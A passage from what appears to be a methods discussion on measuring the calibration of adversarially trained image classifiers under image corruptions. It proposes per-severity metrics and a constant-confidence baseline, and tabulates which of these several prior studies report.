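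4. For each of the 75 corrupted test sets, record accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, log loss, Brier score and AUROC, with T = 1 and with the fitted T. Computing ECE on the pooled images would let underconfidence in fog cancel overconfidence in noise.

5. Average over corruption types separately at each severity, and keep the results for each type. Add a row for a constant confidence equal to clean accuracy. A network whose ECE is no better than that row has not shown that its confidence responds usefully to the image.

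If adversarial training only lowers confidence, its advantage in log loss on corrupted images should mostly disappear once both networks have a fitted temperature T. A remaining advantage in log loss, together with higher accuracy, would mean that the adversarially trained network recognises corrupted images better.

The main studies each report part of this:

| Study | Accuracy on corrupted images | ECE | T fitted on clean images | Log loss or Brier score | Ranking of correct above wrong |
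|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | Yes, also by severity | Corrupted images, averaged over severities | Yes, on the clean test images | Log loss for Gaussian noise only, on 1,000 images | No |
| Croce and colleagues | Yes | Clean images only | Yes, but tested on clean images only | No | No |
| Grabinski and colleagues | No | Clean and attacked images | No | No | Yes, at severity 4 |
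| Hesse and colleagues | Yes, relative to clean accuracy | Clean images only | No | No | No |

Croce and colleagues report AUROC, but for telling CIFAR-10 images apart from images of other datasets, which is a different task. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* reports accuracy and ECE on corrupted images, but averages them over all corruption types and all five severities, so a reader cannot see how either changes with severity.
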